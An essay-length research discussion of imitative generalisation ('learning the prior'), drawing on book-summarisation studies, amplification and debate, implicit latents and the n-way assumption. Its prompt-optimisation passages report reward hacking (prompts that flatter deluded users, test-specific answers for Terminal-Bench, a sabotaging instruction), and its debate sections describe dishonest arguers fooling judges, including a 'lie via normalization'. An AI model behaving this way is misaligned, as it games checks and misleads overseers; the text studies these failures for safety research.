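### How the summaries scored

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary of it, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. They agreed almost 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

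On average, the best model's summaries rated well below human-written ones. Over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, which are scores that human-written summaries sometimes got. The paper's abstract describes this as matching human quality for about 5% of books, but the results count summaries, and each model wrote three per book. Whole-book summaries also rated significantly lower than the individual tasks in the tree. Anyone who looked only at the ratings for individual tasks would have overestimated the quality of the whole-book summaries, because each level passes its mistakes on to the next and labellers judged each merge only against its inputs.

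Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation for the 175-billion-parameter model, and beat it by less for a 6-billion-parameter one. Since the reinforcement-learning models had trained on more data, the team ran a fairer test on the first leaves with the smaller model. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation of 10,000 demonstrations. With 10,000 of each, it did significantly better than imitation of 20,000 demonstrations. A comparison also took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration. So once a model is reasonably good, asking people to compare two answers seems a better use of their time than asking them to write one.

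Two public benchmarks gave weaker evidence. On BookSum, which scores summaries by their overlap with published study guides, the large models beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, a measure of shared words and phrases, but the team couldn't rule out that GPT-3 had seen some of the material. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, a separate question-answering model scored 18.5 when given only the final summary and 21.0 when given only the summaries one level below it, so the last merge discarded facts that some questions needed. The best earlier system, which retrieved passages from the text, scored 32.0. A further problem is that GPT-3 did extremely well on the same questions without any summaries, presumably because it had memorised material from the books.

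A small side experiment bears more directly on predicting from a large latent. The team reran the tree with the question added to every call, so that each call could pass up whatever was relevant to the question. By the researchers' own count, the resulting answers were correct for 29 of 100 questions, while ordinary summaries contained the correct answer for only 10. This method requires rerunning the whole tree for each question.

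### What the tree lost

The researchers' first complaint is that their summaries often read like a list of events. Labellers most often reported that the summaries mixed up characters, crediting actions to the wrong person. One summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

Some of these faults belong to the models of the time, but others come from the split. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The leaf call had only the passage, and the model reported a proposal of marriage. In a mystery, a leaf summary may leave out the clue that explains the ending. Slowly growing love or resentment may consist of dozens of hints, each too small for a chapter summary, and yet be a main theme of the book. A stronger model might guess better about the dance,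 but it has no way to know which detail a later chapter will make important. (A person with access to the tree can trace an isolated error like the marriage proposal back to its passage. There is no such trail for a theme that never got into a leaf.)

The models also drew on knowledge from outside the text. When the researchers renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort", a name that no longer appeared. A summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel mentioned characters who appear only in the main trilogy. Learning the prior requires f to reason from Z as given, even where Z is wrong, but in these cases the models used what they remembered from training instead of relying on the text.

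### Merging or a running summary

Later researchers mostly dropped the human-feedback training and prompted stronger models to do each step. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used prompting to compare merging with a running summary. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books both ways, and paid annotators marked every confusing span. The annotators found 840 problems in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones, even though the running summary gives the model context from earlier chunks. The most common problem in both was a person or object that appears without explanation.

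The likely reason is that rewriting a running summary at each update is harder than merging. The automatic measure, the percentage of sentences free of such problems, shows a similar pattern. GPT-4 scored 89.1 with merging and 82.5 with updating. Claude 2 scored 91.1 and 78.6 with chunks of 2,048 tokens, but the scores were nearly equal, at 90.3 and 90.9, with chunks of 88,000 tokens, which require fewer rewrites. Most of the drop with updating therefore seems to come from the number of rewrites.

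Annotators wanted detail as well as coherence. They preferred the running summaries for their level of detail by 83% to 11%, and preferred the merged ones overall by only 54% to 44%. They also judged the summaries without having read the books, so they would not have noticed fluent but made-up content.

### Whether the summaries are true

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, checked accuracy by hiring people who had already read new novels for pleasure. Fourteen readers judged 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 books. All the summaries came from merging, but chunk sizes ranged from 2,048 to 180,000 tokens, and at the largest size most of the books fit in one chunk.

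| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful claims | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% |

The effects of chunk size and model cannot be separated using the table. Still, GPT-4 with small chunks did as well as GPT-4 Turbo with chunks almost fifty times larger, so larger chunks alone were not enough to improve the summaries. With large chunks, at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries dwelt too much on the ending, whereas the 2021 models' summaries, built from tiny chunks, had tended to favour earlier material.

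About half of the false claims could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, because no sentence in the book contradicted them. Some readers said that for claims about theme or style, the only accurate citation would be the entire book. This is a problem for debate and other schemes that rely on cited passages. Automatic checkers could not replace the readers. The best one, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its context, reached an F1 score of only 0.58 on false claims, where 1 would mean it caught all of them and raised no false alarms.

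Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested an arrangement close to the one OpenAI's team had set aside, in which the model receives passages from the original text as well as the summaries at each merge. They used Llama 3.1 models on 194 books published after 2022, and scored the results by how well their facts matched an expert's plot summary. With the 70-billion-parameter model, ordinary merging scored 42.2 and merging with supporting passages scored 45.6. Passages alone, with no summaries, scored 23.5 because minor dialogue and description filled the space. The researchers also checked the claims for one book by hand, and the share that were correct rose from 59.1% to 72.7% with supporting passages. One book is very little evidence, but the improvement is plausible, since access to the source may let the model correct errors in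 the summaries, such as an invitation to dance described as a "proposal".

A single pass scored 35.2 on the same test. The comparison was not quite fair to the single pass, because the average book was slightly longer than the model's context window and the researchers cut off whatever didn't fit.

### Reading the book whole

That obstacle has since gone. *Attention Flows* (2026) collected summaries of 150 novels from nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longest novel was 488,101 tokens, and each model can take in more than 500,000 at once. Being able to take in a whole book doesn't guarantee that a model uses all of it well. In *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), models received a whole recent novel and had to tell true claims about it from false ones. On average they got 59.8% of pairs right when a single sentence from the novel was enough to decide, and 41.6% when the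 answer depended on the book as a whole. The best of those models, GPT-4o, is now more than two years old.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise 25 classics from the full text and, separately, from memory. For most books, the summaries made from the full text were judged better, often by a wide margin. But summaries from memory did better for *Ulysses* in most comparisons, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book in the set, they won by a wide margin with some combinations of writer and judge. The researchers suspect that the models lose track of the middle of very long inputs. The same two models compared the summaries for completeness without seeing the book, so an invented episode could have counted in a summary's favour. The result also adds to the worry about Voldemort, because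 if a model can summarise a famous novel well without reading it, a good summary is poor evidence that the model read it.

*LongNovel* (2026) argues that longer context windows alone have not solved the problem of false statements in summaries. It tests whether models can spot such statements in summaries of up to 100,000 tokens of fiction, and reports that the task remains challenging for models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of these studies has a current model summarise the same new books both by merging and in one pass, and then asks people who have read the books to grade the summaries. This makes it hard to say whether splitting a novel still improves the summary when the model could read the whole book at once.

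Merging is still used as a component. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses merging and running summaries over chunks of about 2,048 tokens as its standard methods. The retrieval system in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) summarises chunks and then merges the summaries to get an overview of a story.

Researchers also split books to test models that read them whole. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) gives models up to 114,000 tokens of a novel but draws each of its 814 test questions from a 4,000-token chunk. For the Chinese novels in *LongNovel*, annotators summarised sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and a language model compressed those summaries into the reference for the longer text. The human reference for a 100,000-token stretch of fiction is therefore built from summaries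 of its parts, and it may miss the same scattered hints that the 2021 summaries left out.

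## Predicting from a latent too large to read

The book summariser had to compress each passage before anyone knew which details would matter. But a forecaster who uses a library as Z has the question x from the start and can leave most of the library unread. *Notes on Learning the Prior* illustrates this with Barnes's dog breeds, where someone labelling one photograph needs only the descriptions of dogs that look similar.

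Those descriptions still have to be found by comparing the photograph with the library's contents. In a footnote to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Barnes specifies that this requires an aligned model with enough time and capacity to read Z and pull out the relevant parts for the human. A forecast from a large Z is therefore only as trustworthy as that model's search.

### One forecast by amplification and by debate

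The question whether a country's wheat exports will rise next year shows what the search involves. The numbers here are invented. Last year the country harvested 25 million tonnes, used 15 million and exported 10 million. The question states that spring rain was 20% lower this year. With amplification, the forecast might go as follows:

1. The person asks what wheat exports depend on. A copy of the predictor reads the library's index and a few opening pages, and answers that they depend on the harvest, use at home, stocks and trade policy.
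2. The person asks about each of these. One copy finds a rule that every 10% shortfall in rain cuts the harvest by 6%, which gives 22 million tonnes. Others report that use at home hardly changes, that traders release about 1 million tonnes from stocks after a poor harvest, and that no change in trade policy is due.
3. The person works out expected exports of 22 − 15 + 1 = 8 million tonnes.
4. The person asks how far off such harvest estimates tend to be, and a copy finds a standard deviation of 2 million tonnes. Exports will beat last year's 10 million only if the harvest comes in more than one standard deviation high, which has a probability of about 16%.

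The copies have read several chapters, while the person has read perhaps half a page. The 16% figure then becomes the training target for f, regardless of what exports turn out to be.

Now suppose the copies missed a passage in a history of irrigation. Farms in the north have installed pumps, so the same shortfall in rain now reduces the harvest by only half as much. With this included, the harvest estimate becomes 23.5 million tonnes, expected exports become 9.5 million, and the probability of a rise increases to 40%. The person can't tell from the copies' answers that anything is missing. To find the passage, the person would have had to ask whether the rain rule has exceptions, and a copy would have had to look under irrigation.

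In a debate, one side argues for 16% and cites the rain rule. The other side has a reason to look for exceptions because it wants to win, and it cites the passage about pumps. The first side might reply with a passage about how much of the pumped water comes from the same spring rain. The judge accepts all three passages as true and decides only what they imply for exports. Debate seems better suited than amplification to finding a single overlooked passage, because in amplification nobody looks for exceptions unless the person thinks to ask. But if neither debater finds the pumps, the answer is 16% again. A dishonest debater may also be able to make an argument so long that the opponent can't locate its flaw.

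One commenter asked Christiano whether these helpers bring back the original problem, since they are neural networks too and, if trained on the old questions in D, might behave differently on the new ones in D*. Christiano answered that a developer should train separate models for D and D*, or one model on both, but should never train a model on D alone and then run it on D*. The copies that search the library for next year's forecasts must therefore be trained on next year's questions. This can be done before the outcomes are known, because the training targets come from people using Z.

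### When the relevant part is large

Some forecasts depend on many passages that each matter little. Suppose a forecast of a recession starts at 50% and 1,000 passages bear on it. Of these, 700 each raise the log-odds by 0.005, and 300 each lower them by the same amount. Together they add 2 to the log-odds, which raises the forecast to 88%. A debater who cites ten of the 700 adds only 0.05, which moves the judge to 51%.

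An amplified human can handle this case by having copies add up the effects section by section. Debaters can handle it too if one states a total and the other disputes a subtotal, then a smaller subtotal within it, until the disputed passage is short enough to show the judge. Both methods rely on the effects combining in a known way, such as addition. Neither helps much when the effect depends on reading the passages together, as with an unreliable narrator.

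Another problem is that a short passage can affect many questions without resembling any of them. For example, a preface might contain a note that all harvest figures before 1990 leave out the northern provinces, but someone asking about exports would have no reason to open it.

At the extreme, the relevant material is all of D. The same commenter asked why, if amplification can handle an enormous Z, people shouldn't drop Z and give the amplified human D instead. Christiano replied that amplification would then have to work out what to do with D, at least as well as ordinary machine learning does. The commenter added that Z is much smaller than D if it holds only the lessons, so it is worth extracting them once. Without Z, answering each question about wheat would require studying billions of old forecasts again.

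### A latent that nobody writes down

Christiano considers text expressive enough for Z, at least if amplification and debate work at all. But he thinks complex beliefs might need a text many orders of magnitude larger than f. Nobody could edit such a text as a whole, and a long enough one would not fit on any disk. His solution is an implicit latent, where a model M_z returns parts of Z on request. The rest of Z exists only in the sense that M_z would return it if someone asked.

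In the simplest version, M_z takes a number i and returns the i-th word of Z. Christiano thinks this flat text is probably unworkable because it makes M_z's job too hard. He does not go into detail, but some of the difficulties are easy to see. To return word 4,000,000,017, M_z has to determine which sentence the word belongs to and how that sentence began, although it may never have produced the earlier words. If the search adds one word to the first chapter, every later word shifts position. A regularity that a network stores compactly also has to be written out in full in Z, spread over positions unrelated to its meaning.

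He is more hopeful about a tree. The top of the tree is an object too complex for a person to understand, such as a complete model of the world grain trade. M_z relates it to slightly simpler objects, such as models of each country's harvest, and relates each of those to simpler ones, until it reaches statements a person can read, like the rain rule. With ten parts per object and twelve levels below the top, the tree has a trillion leaves, but reaching any one of them takes only twelve calls to M_z because each call unpacks one level. The person forecasting wheat exports would open only one country's branch.

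This design goes back to Christiano's earlier thinking about AI systems that store information in forms their overseers can't read. In his simplest example, image compression, one network turns a picture into a code and another turns the code back into a picture. An overseer can train both by judging how closely the restored picture matches the original, without understanding the code. The tree applies this idea one level at a time, with people judging each object through the simpler objects below it. Unlike a restored picture, though, a model of the grain trade has no original to compare it with, so people can only judge whether its parts are believable and fit together.

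A printed library gives every reader the same text, but an implicit latent may not. Two copies working on the wheat question might request the rain rule by different routes through the tree and receive different figures. M_z should at least not be given x, because it could then tailor the rule to the forecast. Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 debate paper, discusses a related problem in notes that Evan Hubinger published in 2022. Irving points out that the truth of "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" depends on what the words mean. He would like people to be able to cross-examine the model by asking separately what a husky is and what "fluffy" means.

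Another possible weakness is that some question in D* may open a branch that no question in D opens, so the recorded answers would never have tested it. Christiano answers that whoever estimates Prior(Z) has a reason to open every branch, because an unused branch shows that Z is more complicated than it needs to be. This relies heavily on the estimate of Prior(Z), which is harder to produce than a forecast.

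### Searching with a compact code

The search for Z* has to compare many candidates, and if each candidate is a separate network M_z, f would need to take a whole network as input. Christiano suggests using one network for all the candidates and adding a second input, a compact code z. M_z(i, z) returns part i of the latent that z stands for. With z as a list of, say, 1,000 numbers, one list gives a library with the rain rule and a slightly different list gives a library with the irrigation exception added. Training would proceed roughly as follows:

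1. People propose latents, or changes to the current one. For latents too large to read, they do this with the help of amplification.
2. M_z learns to imitate these proposals, so different codes produce different latents of the kind people would suggest.
3. f(y|x,z) learns from amplified humans or debates. Whenever someone wants to consult Z, they call M_z with the current code. A model of Prior(z) learns in the same way.
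4. The search adjusts z to maximise log Prior(z) plus the sum of log f(y|x,z) over D.

The first step replaces blind editing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 15 million ways to change one word on a 300-word page, nearly all of them pointless. A person who sees that forecasts for the north are consistently too low would instead try an exception for irrigated farms. Once M_z has learned to make such changes, adjusting z moves from one sensible library to another. Because z consists of numbers, the search can also use gradients. f only has to be accurate for latents close to the current one.

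Christiano bases the plan on two hopes: that learning to imitate human exploration is easy compared with the rest of the training, and that searching among the latents people would explore is easier than the corresponding search over neural networks. He considers both quite plausible, though he also describes training M_z as an open machine-learning problem.

People can't read the winning code z* itself, only what M_z returns for it, which is readable because M_z learned from human proposals. f is trained to predict the judgement of a person who sees only M_z's output, so training doesn't reward f for extracting anything else from z. Both protections come from training and weaken when the search reaches codes unlike those in training. M_z may then return text that nobody would have proposed, and an f that takes z directly may respond to numbers in z that correspond to no text. As with an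 ordinary Z, people would have to keep judging samples from wherever the search currently is.

The code may also be too small to hold what D teaches. A list of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 2,000 bytes, about a page of text, so choosing z* can bring in at most that much information from D, however large a library M_z unpacks from z*. A network fitted directly to D can store gigabytes. To compete with that network, the code has to be far larger, perhaps about as large as the network itself, unless the people who trained M_z already knew most of the lessons of D.

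### Prompt optimisation as a small version

Prompt optimisation is a search of this kind on short texts. The prompt corresponds to Z, the model that follows the prompt corresponds to f, and the model that revises the prompt corresponds to the model that imitates human exploration. In the optimiser GEPA, the revising model receives a batch of attempts and their scores before it proposes a change. In 2026, a reader of *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* pointed out its "big similarities to imitative generalization" and said they knew of no empirical work on that technique.

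Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only for users who had previously followed AI advice uncritically. Models trained by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned in their reasoning that they treated the two groups differently. The optimised prompt described the whole procedure, listing signs for recognising each type of user and a reply for each. When another model deleted such passages, the flawed reward fell and the reward the researchers cared about generally rose. A readable Z is supposed to allow this kind of inspection.

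In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, and Biddulph and Carroll suspect that some strategies are hard to put into words. Showing the optimiser examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. *GEPA* (2025) claims in its full title that this kind of search can outperform reinforcement learning, so which method does better probably depends a good deal on the task.

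Readable text can also have effects that its meaning doesn't explain. In one of Biddulph and Carroll's settings, the deletions left an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which was enough to make the model more likely to confirm delusions. *GEPA* reversed the goal and searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The instruction could add material such as trivia, but it could not contradict the task or leave out anything needed to solve it. The resulting instruction cut the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 76% to 10%. A person would probably have skipped the trivia and done about as well as before. The search for Z could exploit any such difference between f and human readers.

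The search may also fill the text with details specific to individual tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised an agent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 over two phases. Much of the new text was notes on individual test tasks, such as the exact folder and status code that a checker expected from a web server. Any reader can see that these notes are answers to particular tests. A Prior(Z) term would presumably penalise them, since few people would find them plausible as general advice.

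In other cases the search finds a real pattern that may not last. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) kept an "unsafe" label out of both the agents' observations and GEPA's feedback, but the optimised prompts still picked up signals that predicted it. Because the prompts stated the rule in words, the researchers could see what the agents relied on. They then tested the same prompts after balancing or reversing the mapping between rank and label. Barnes's labellers could similarly test a written rule about white pixels on a husky standing on grass.

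These prompts are all short enough for one person to read, so they don't test retrieval, M_z or a compact code. They only test the search, and they are fairly good evidence that a model can propose useful changes to a text and mostly keep it readable.

### Z as the network's own weights

About a year after proposing M_z, Christiano had largely given up on it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes his comment that he had originally imagined a Z much bigger than a neural network, with another network as its compressed form. He now thought Z would have to reflect "something more like the structure of the unaligned neural network", meaning the network that ordinary training would fit to D. He reasoned that this network's weights are already a condensed version of D and that Z only has to compete with them, so he expected Z to be roughly their size.

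Irving reached a similar view. He wrote that nobody really believes Z should be a wall of text, and he pictured a network that produces statements when asked. He thought Z would likely end up being the network's weights, so the finished system would have no separate object called the prior. The rain rule would then not be written down until someone asked for it.

Barnes's annotated network is the most concrete version of this. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and that lets them predict the answers in D. In the wheat example, one part of the network might be annotated as estimating the harvest from rainfall. Barnes suggests starting from a network already trained on D, so that it contains useful features before anyone annotates it. This is consistent with the rule that f must learn only from human judgement, because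 the network is part of Z, and the recorded answers are allowed to shape Z.

Amplification would still be needed here, since nobody can read the notes on billions of weights. Copies could examine the network part by part and report upwards, much as they would with Christiano's tree. But training would have determined these parts, so they may not match any human concept, whereas M_z's objects come from human proposals and at least start out as things people can think about. Barnes acknowledges that it isn't clear what weights and notes would let a person use everything a network has learned, or judge whether it is plausible.

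Microscope AI, a proposal in which people study a trained network with interpretability tools, use what they learn and never run the network directly, faces the same difficulty. Barnes sees it converging with imitative generalisation, which searches from the start for a version of the network that people can understand, whereas Microscope AI extracts one after training. She cites the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of visualisations of the important neurons and layers in several image networks. Its makers learned a lot from it about how to tell dog breeds apart. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z is the weights, imitative generalisation may collapse into a form of Microscope AI. Irving, replying to that post, doubted that better tools would be enough. If some of a network's knowledge is statistical, he could not see how to communicate it to people without some simplifying assumption.

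As Irving describes it, Christiano hopes that the tree of human judgements will contain a "homomorphic image" of the network, with a counterpart for each of its steps. Irving thought this would be great but probably impractical. He preferred a method that stops at questions it cannot resolve and admits uncertainty, hoping it could resolve enough of the others. In the wheat forecast, people might accept the harvest estimate but fail to make sense of another part that predicts prices, and so give a wider range. Their forecast would be less accurate than the network's if the price part was right.

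Christiano decided to start with a person who has plenty of time to examine a Z as large as a network's weights, and to return to people with limited time only if that worked. He expected the second step to be straightforward. That may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a network's knowledge can be divided among many readers about as easily as the text of a library.

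## Judging whether a large latent is plausible as a whole

Estimating Prior(Z) requires judging all of Z, even though a forecaster can leave most of it unread. Read literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* applies this reading to an implicit latent, where the probability covers everything M_z could return. A single statement that is certainly false therefore makes Prior(Z) zero, even if no forecast uses it.

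The probability that every statement in Z is true depends on how the statements are related, so checking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose that Z consists of 1,000 statements and that a person gives each a probability of 0.999. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If they are 1,000 rewordings of a single statement, the probability is 0.999. If exactly one of them has to be false and each is equally likely to be the false one, the probability is zero. Copies of a predictor that are each given one statement would output the same thousand numbers in all three cases.

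The search for Z* could exploit mistakes in either direction about whether a latent's statements are independent. If each statement has probability 0.9, treating 1,000 rewordings of one idea as independent gives a joint probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so a latent would be heavily penalized for explaining the idea in several ways. Treating 1,000 separate guesses as rewordings gives 0.9, so a latent could add speculation without being judged less plausible.

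The other half of the objective avoids this problem because it treats the data points as independent given Z. The statements inside Z can't be treated as independent of each other. The chain rule of probability still splits the estimate exactly, into the probability of the first statement times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. But the last factor is the probability of one statement given 999 others, and to judge it a person has to know which of the 999 matter.

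### From huskies to tomatoes

The judgment would be easier if the statements fell into groups, with strong dependence inside each group and none between groups. Irving argued against expecting this in January 2021, in notes that Hubinger published in 2022. Irving starts with the statement that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and rewords it slightly several times. Each version has a probability of about 0.9, and so does any combination of them, because they are nearly the same claim. Adding the statement that tomatoes are usually red lowers the joint probability to about 0.8, because it has little to do with huskies.

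The difficulty arises because neural networks typically represent statements as points in a continuous space, so a path of small steps connects any two statements, however unrelated. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which a network produced mostly grammatical sentences along such paths, and neighbouring sentences often shared a topic and vocabulary.

An invented chain shows why this matters. Let 1,000 statements lead from huskies to tomatoes, each with a probability of 0.9, and let each be true with probability 0.999 if the one before it is true. Statements 1 and 2 are then both true with probability 0.899, statements 1 and 70 with probability 0.855, and statements 1 and 1,000 with probability 0.81, which is what independence would give. The dependence fades without ever stopping at a boundary. Suppose that someone cuts the chain anyway and multiplies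 the groups together as if they were independent:

| Number of groups | Statements per group | Estimate that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut) | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |

Only the top row is right. Each cut multiplies the estimate by about 0.9, and all positions on the chain are equally good places to cut.

Irving also concludes that a statement can't be independent of all the rest once its n nearest neighbours are known, because huge sets of highly dependent statements exist. This doesn't seem to follow, since in the invented chain all neighbouring statements are strongly correlated, yet each one depends on the rest only through the two beside it. His conclusion may still hold for real rewordings, which are more like many reports of one fact than a chain, because each further report adds a little information.

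The path can also contain contradictory statements. One path in Bowman and colleagues' experiment passed through "i can't do it" and then "i can do it". If M_z returned both as facts, Prior(Z) would be zero. Irving suggests attaching probabilities to statements so that Z can express uncertainty, but then a person has to judge whether all those probabilities are consistent, which is no easier.

### The n-way assumption

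Irving tentatively addresses this problem with the n-way assumption, under which the probability of all of Z can be computed from the probabilities of groups of n statements. He admits that he is handwaving and doesn't explain how to do the computation. He models the assumption on a Wiener process, a continuous random path whose past and future are independent once its present position is known, so pairs of points are enough to compute the probability of the whole path. Pairs are also enough in the invented chain, but only if you already know that each statement depends just on the one before it.

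People judge a whole book in a similar way, basing their opinion on a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. Irving points out that a dishonest arguer can exploit this by choosing statements that seem independent but are not, which makes the whole set look far less probable than it is.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the notes with Irving, did not see why ordinary debate would fail. In his example, debater A claims that Prior(Z) is 10⁻³⁰. A splits Z into halves and gives the first half a probability of 10⁻¹³ and the second, given the first, 10⁻¹⁷. Debater B says Prior(Z) is 10⁻²⁴ because the second half has a probability of 10⁻¹¹ given the first. They agree about the first half, so they split the second, and they keep splitting until they disagree about a single sentence, "a husky is a type of dog". A then argues that this sentence has a probability of 0.99 by itself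 and that nothing else in Z materially changes this.

Irving replied that the protocol seems to assume n = 2. The debaters do nearly all the splitting, and the human judges only one or two statements at the end. If those judgements were enough to rebuild Prior(Z), pairs would determine the whole. Shah answered that the human would not settle the last step alone. The debaters would also debate the probability of one sentence given all the others, quoting from the rest of Z as in any debate about a long text. Irving was not persuaded, because a protocol that works for some questions need not work for all. Neither could say what the transcripts would look like, and Irving took this as a sign that the protocol may not exist or may take work to find.

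Shah's proposal handles dependence well when a single passage elsewhere in Z undermines the husky sentence, because B can quote that passage. But if the sentence becomes doubtful only in light of 300 passages together, B has no short piece of evidence to show the judge.

Repeated halving can also make a disagreement too small to judge. Suppose Z has 1,024 sentences and a dishonest debater spreads the error evenly across them. After ten rounds, the millionfold difference between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴ becomes a choice between 93.5% and 94.7% for one sentence. With about a million sentences, the choice is between 99.9934% and 99.9947%. People cannot reliably make such distinctions, but the right answer for the whole depends on them.

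### A four-sided die

*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a fair four-sided die to show that the n-way assumption, taken literally, is false. The three events are that the result is in {1,2}, in {1,3}, and in {1,4}. Each has a probability of 1/2. Any two of them occur together only when the result is 1, and so do all three, so each pair has a probability of 1/4 and so does the triple.

If {2,3} replaces {1,4}, each event still has a probability of 1/2 and each pair a probability of 1/4, but no result belongs to all three sets, so the three events never occur together. Someone who knows only the single and pairwise probabilities cannot tell whether the probability of all three occurring is 1/4 or 0. Every pair also looks independent, since 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a debater could cite this as evidence that the probability is 1/8, which is wrong in both cases.

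Checking larger groups of statements can fail in the same way. One example has n fair coin tosses, where n is even, and n + 1 statements: one for each coin, that it landed heads, and one that the number of heads is even. The probability that any given n of these statements are all true is 1/2ⁿ, and so is the probability that all n + 1 are true. If the last statement is changed to "odd", the probability for each group of n is still 1/2ⁿ, but the full set cannot be true. Ordinary prose can also be inconsistent only as a whole, as with the memoir's departure at noon, three-hour journey and arrival at one.

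### Adding a safety margin

Irving did not need the n-way assumption to be exactly true. Shah worried that a sufficiently intelligent model would eventually find an argument that exploits the error, and Irving answered that it would not necessarily do so. He compared this to a numerically stable calculation, which returns the exact answer to a problem very close to the one posed, even when the input is chosen to cause trouble. If people understood how the assumption fails, they could leave a large enough margin for error to cover the failures, and that margin need not grow without limit as models improve.

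How much slack pairs would require depends heavily on the size of Z. Suppose people have established that every pair among the earlier 1,000 statements, each with probability 0.999, is independent. The probability that all 1,000 are true can still lie anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.5. That is a range of about 6 in natural logarithms, which is tolerable in the husky comparison, where the human prior counted against the white-pixel rule by 15. With a million such statements, the range runs from zero to about 0.001, so no finite margin on the logarithm covers it. Full independence would give roughly 10⁻⁴³⁵.

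These ranges are easy to work out because the statements are interchangeable. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, study the general problem of finding the lowest and highest possible probability that at least one of several events occurs, given the probabilities of some combinations of them. If each event is one statement being false, subtracting these bounds from 1 gives the range for all the statements being true. The standard method uses one variable for each way of making the statements true or false, so 1,000 statements need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variables. They prove that finding either end of the range is NP-hard even when the only probabilities given are for single events and pairs, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

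Margins are still possible, since looser bounds often take little compute and particular structures may be easy. But a developer would have to know something about how the statements in Z depend on one another, because collecting more pairwise judgements would not be enough.

### Larger groups for stronger models

Shah suggested raising n as models become more intelligent, so that misleading arguments still exist but are very hard to find. *Computing the probability of intersection* (Barvinok, 2025) gives conditions under which fairly small groups are enough. Each statement must depend on only a few underlying facts, share facts with only a few other statements, and be very unlikely to be false. The required group size then grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements, so doubling the length of Z hardly changes it.

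Even in the mildest case the theorem covers, each statement must have a probability below about 0.0003 of being false, so statements with a 0.999 probability of being true do not qualify. The group size also grows exponentially with the number of other statements that any one statement shares facts with. Each point on a path from huskies to tomatoes has hundreds of overlapping neighbours, so the guarantee is useless there.

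Without assumptions about dependence, the groups must be larger. Barvinok reports an older result by Linial and Nisan that groups of about √N are needed to approximate the probability that at least one of N events occurs. For a million statements that means groups of 1,000, and nobody can judge the joint probability of 1,000 statements at once. The probability that at least one statement is false is also the wrong quantity to approximate for a large Z. Shah's debaters, who assign Z probabilities of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻²⁴, agree on that quantity to more than 20 decimal places and dispute only the tiny probability that everything in Z is true.

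### Comparing two latents

Barnes has people compare two latents instead of scoring one, so nobody has to produce a number like 10⁻³⁰. If two libraries differ in one statement, the probability of everything they share cancels, and the ratio of their priors is the probability of the new statement given the rest of the library, divided by the probability of the old one given the rest. Both probabilities still depend on the rest of the library, so someone has to notice which other passages bear on the change.

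Comparisons also have to be consistent with each other over a long search. Suppose a search passes through 100 latents and returns to its starting point, and people judge each latent 1.1 times as plausible as the one before. Multiplying the ratios implies that the first latent is about 13,800 times as plausible as itself. Each comparison looks reasonable on its own, so a person who sees only two neighbouring latents cannot detect the inconsistency.

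Irving describes a similar failure within a single latent. He imagines a closed loop of statements, too long for any one debate to cover, and a model that assigns high probability to whichever part is being debated. He calls this a "lie via normalization" because the probabilities of rival possibilities have to add up to 1, and these would not. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true, a model could give 5% to each of the ten that come up in a debate without arousing suspicion. But if it gave 5% to all 1,000, the probabilities would add up to 50 instead of 1.

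A scheme that really estimated Prior(Z) would have to sample around the loop, which Irving thinks is what learning the prior could add to ordinary debate. Asking about 50 random hypotheses would reveal the inflated total, but would probably miss a model that inflated only three of the thousand.

### Consistency across debates

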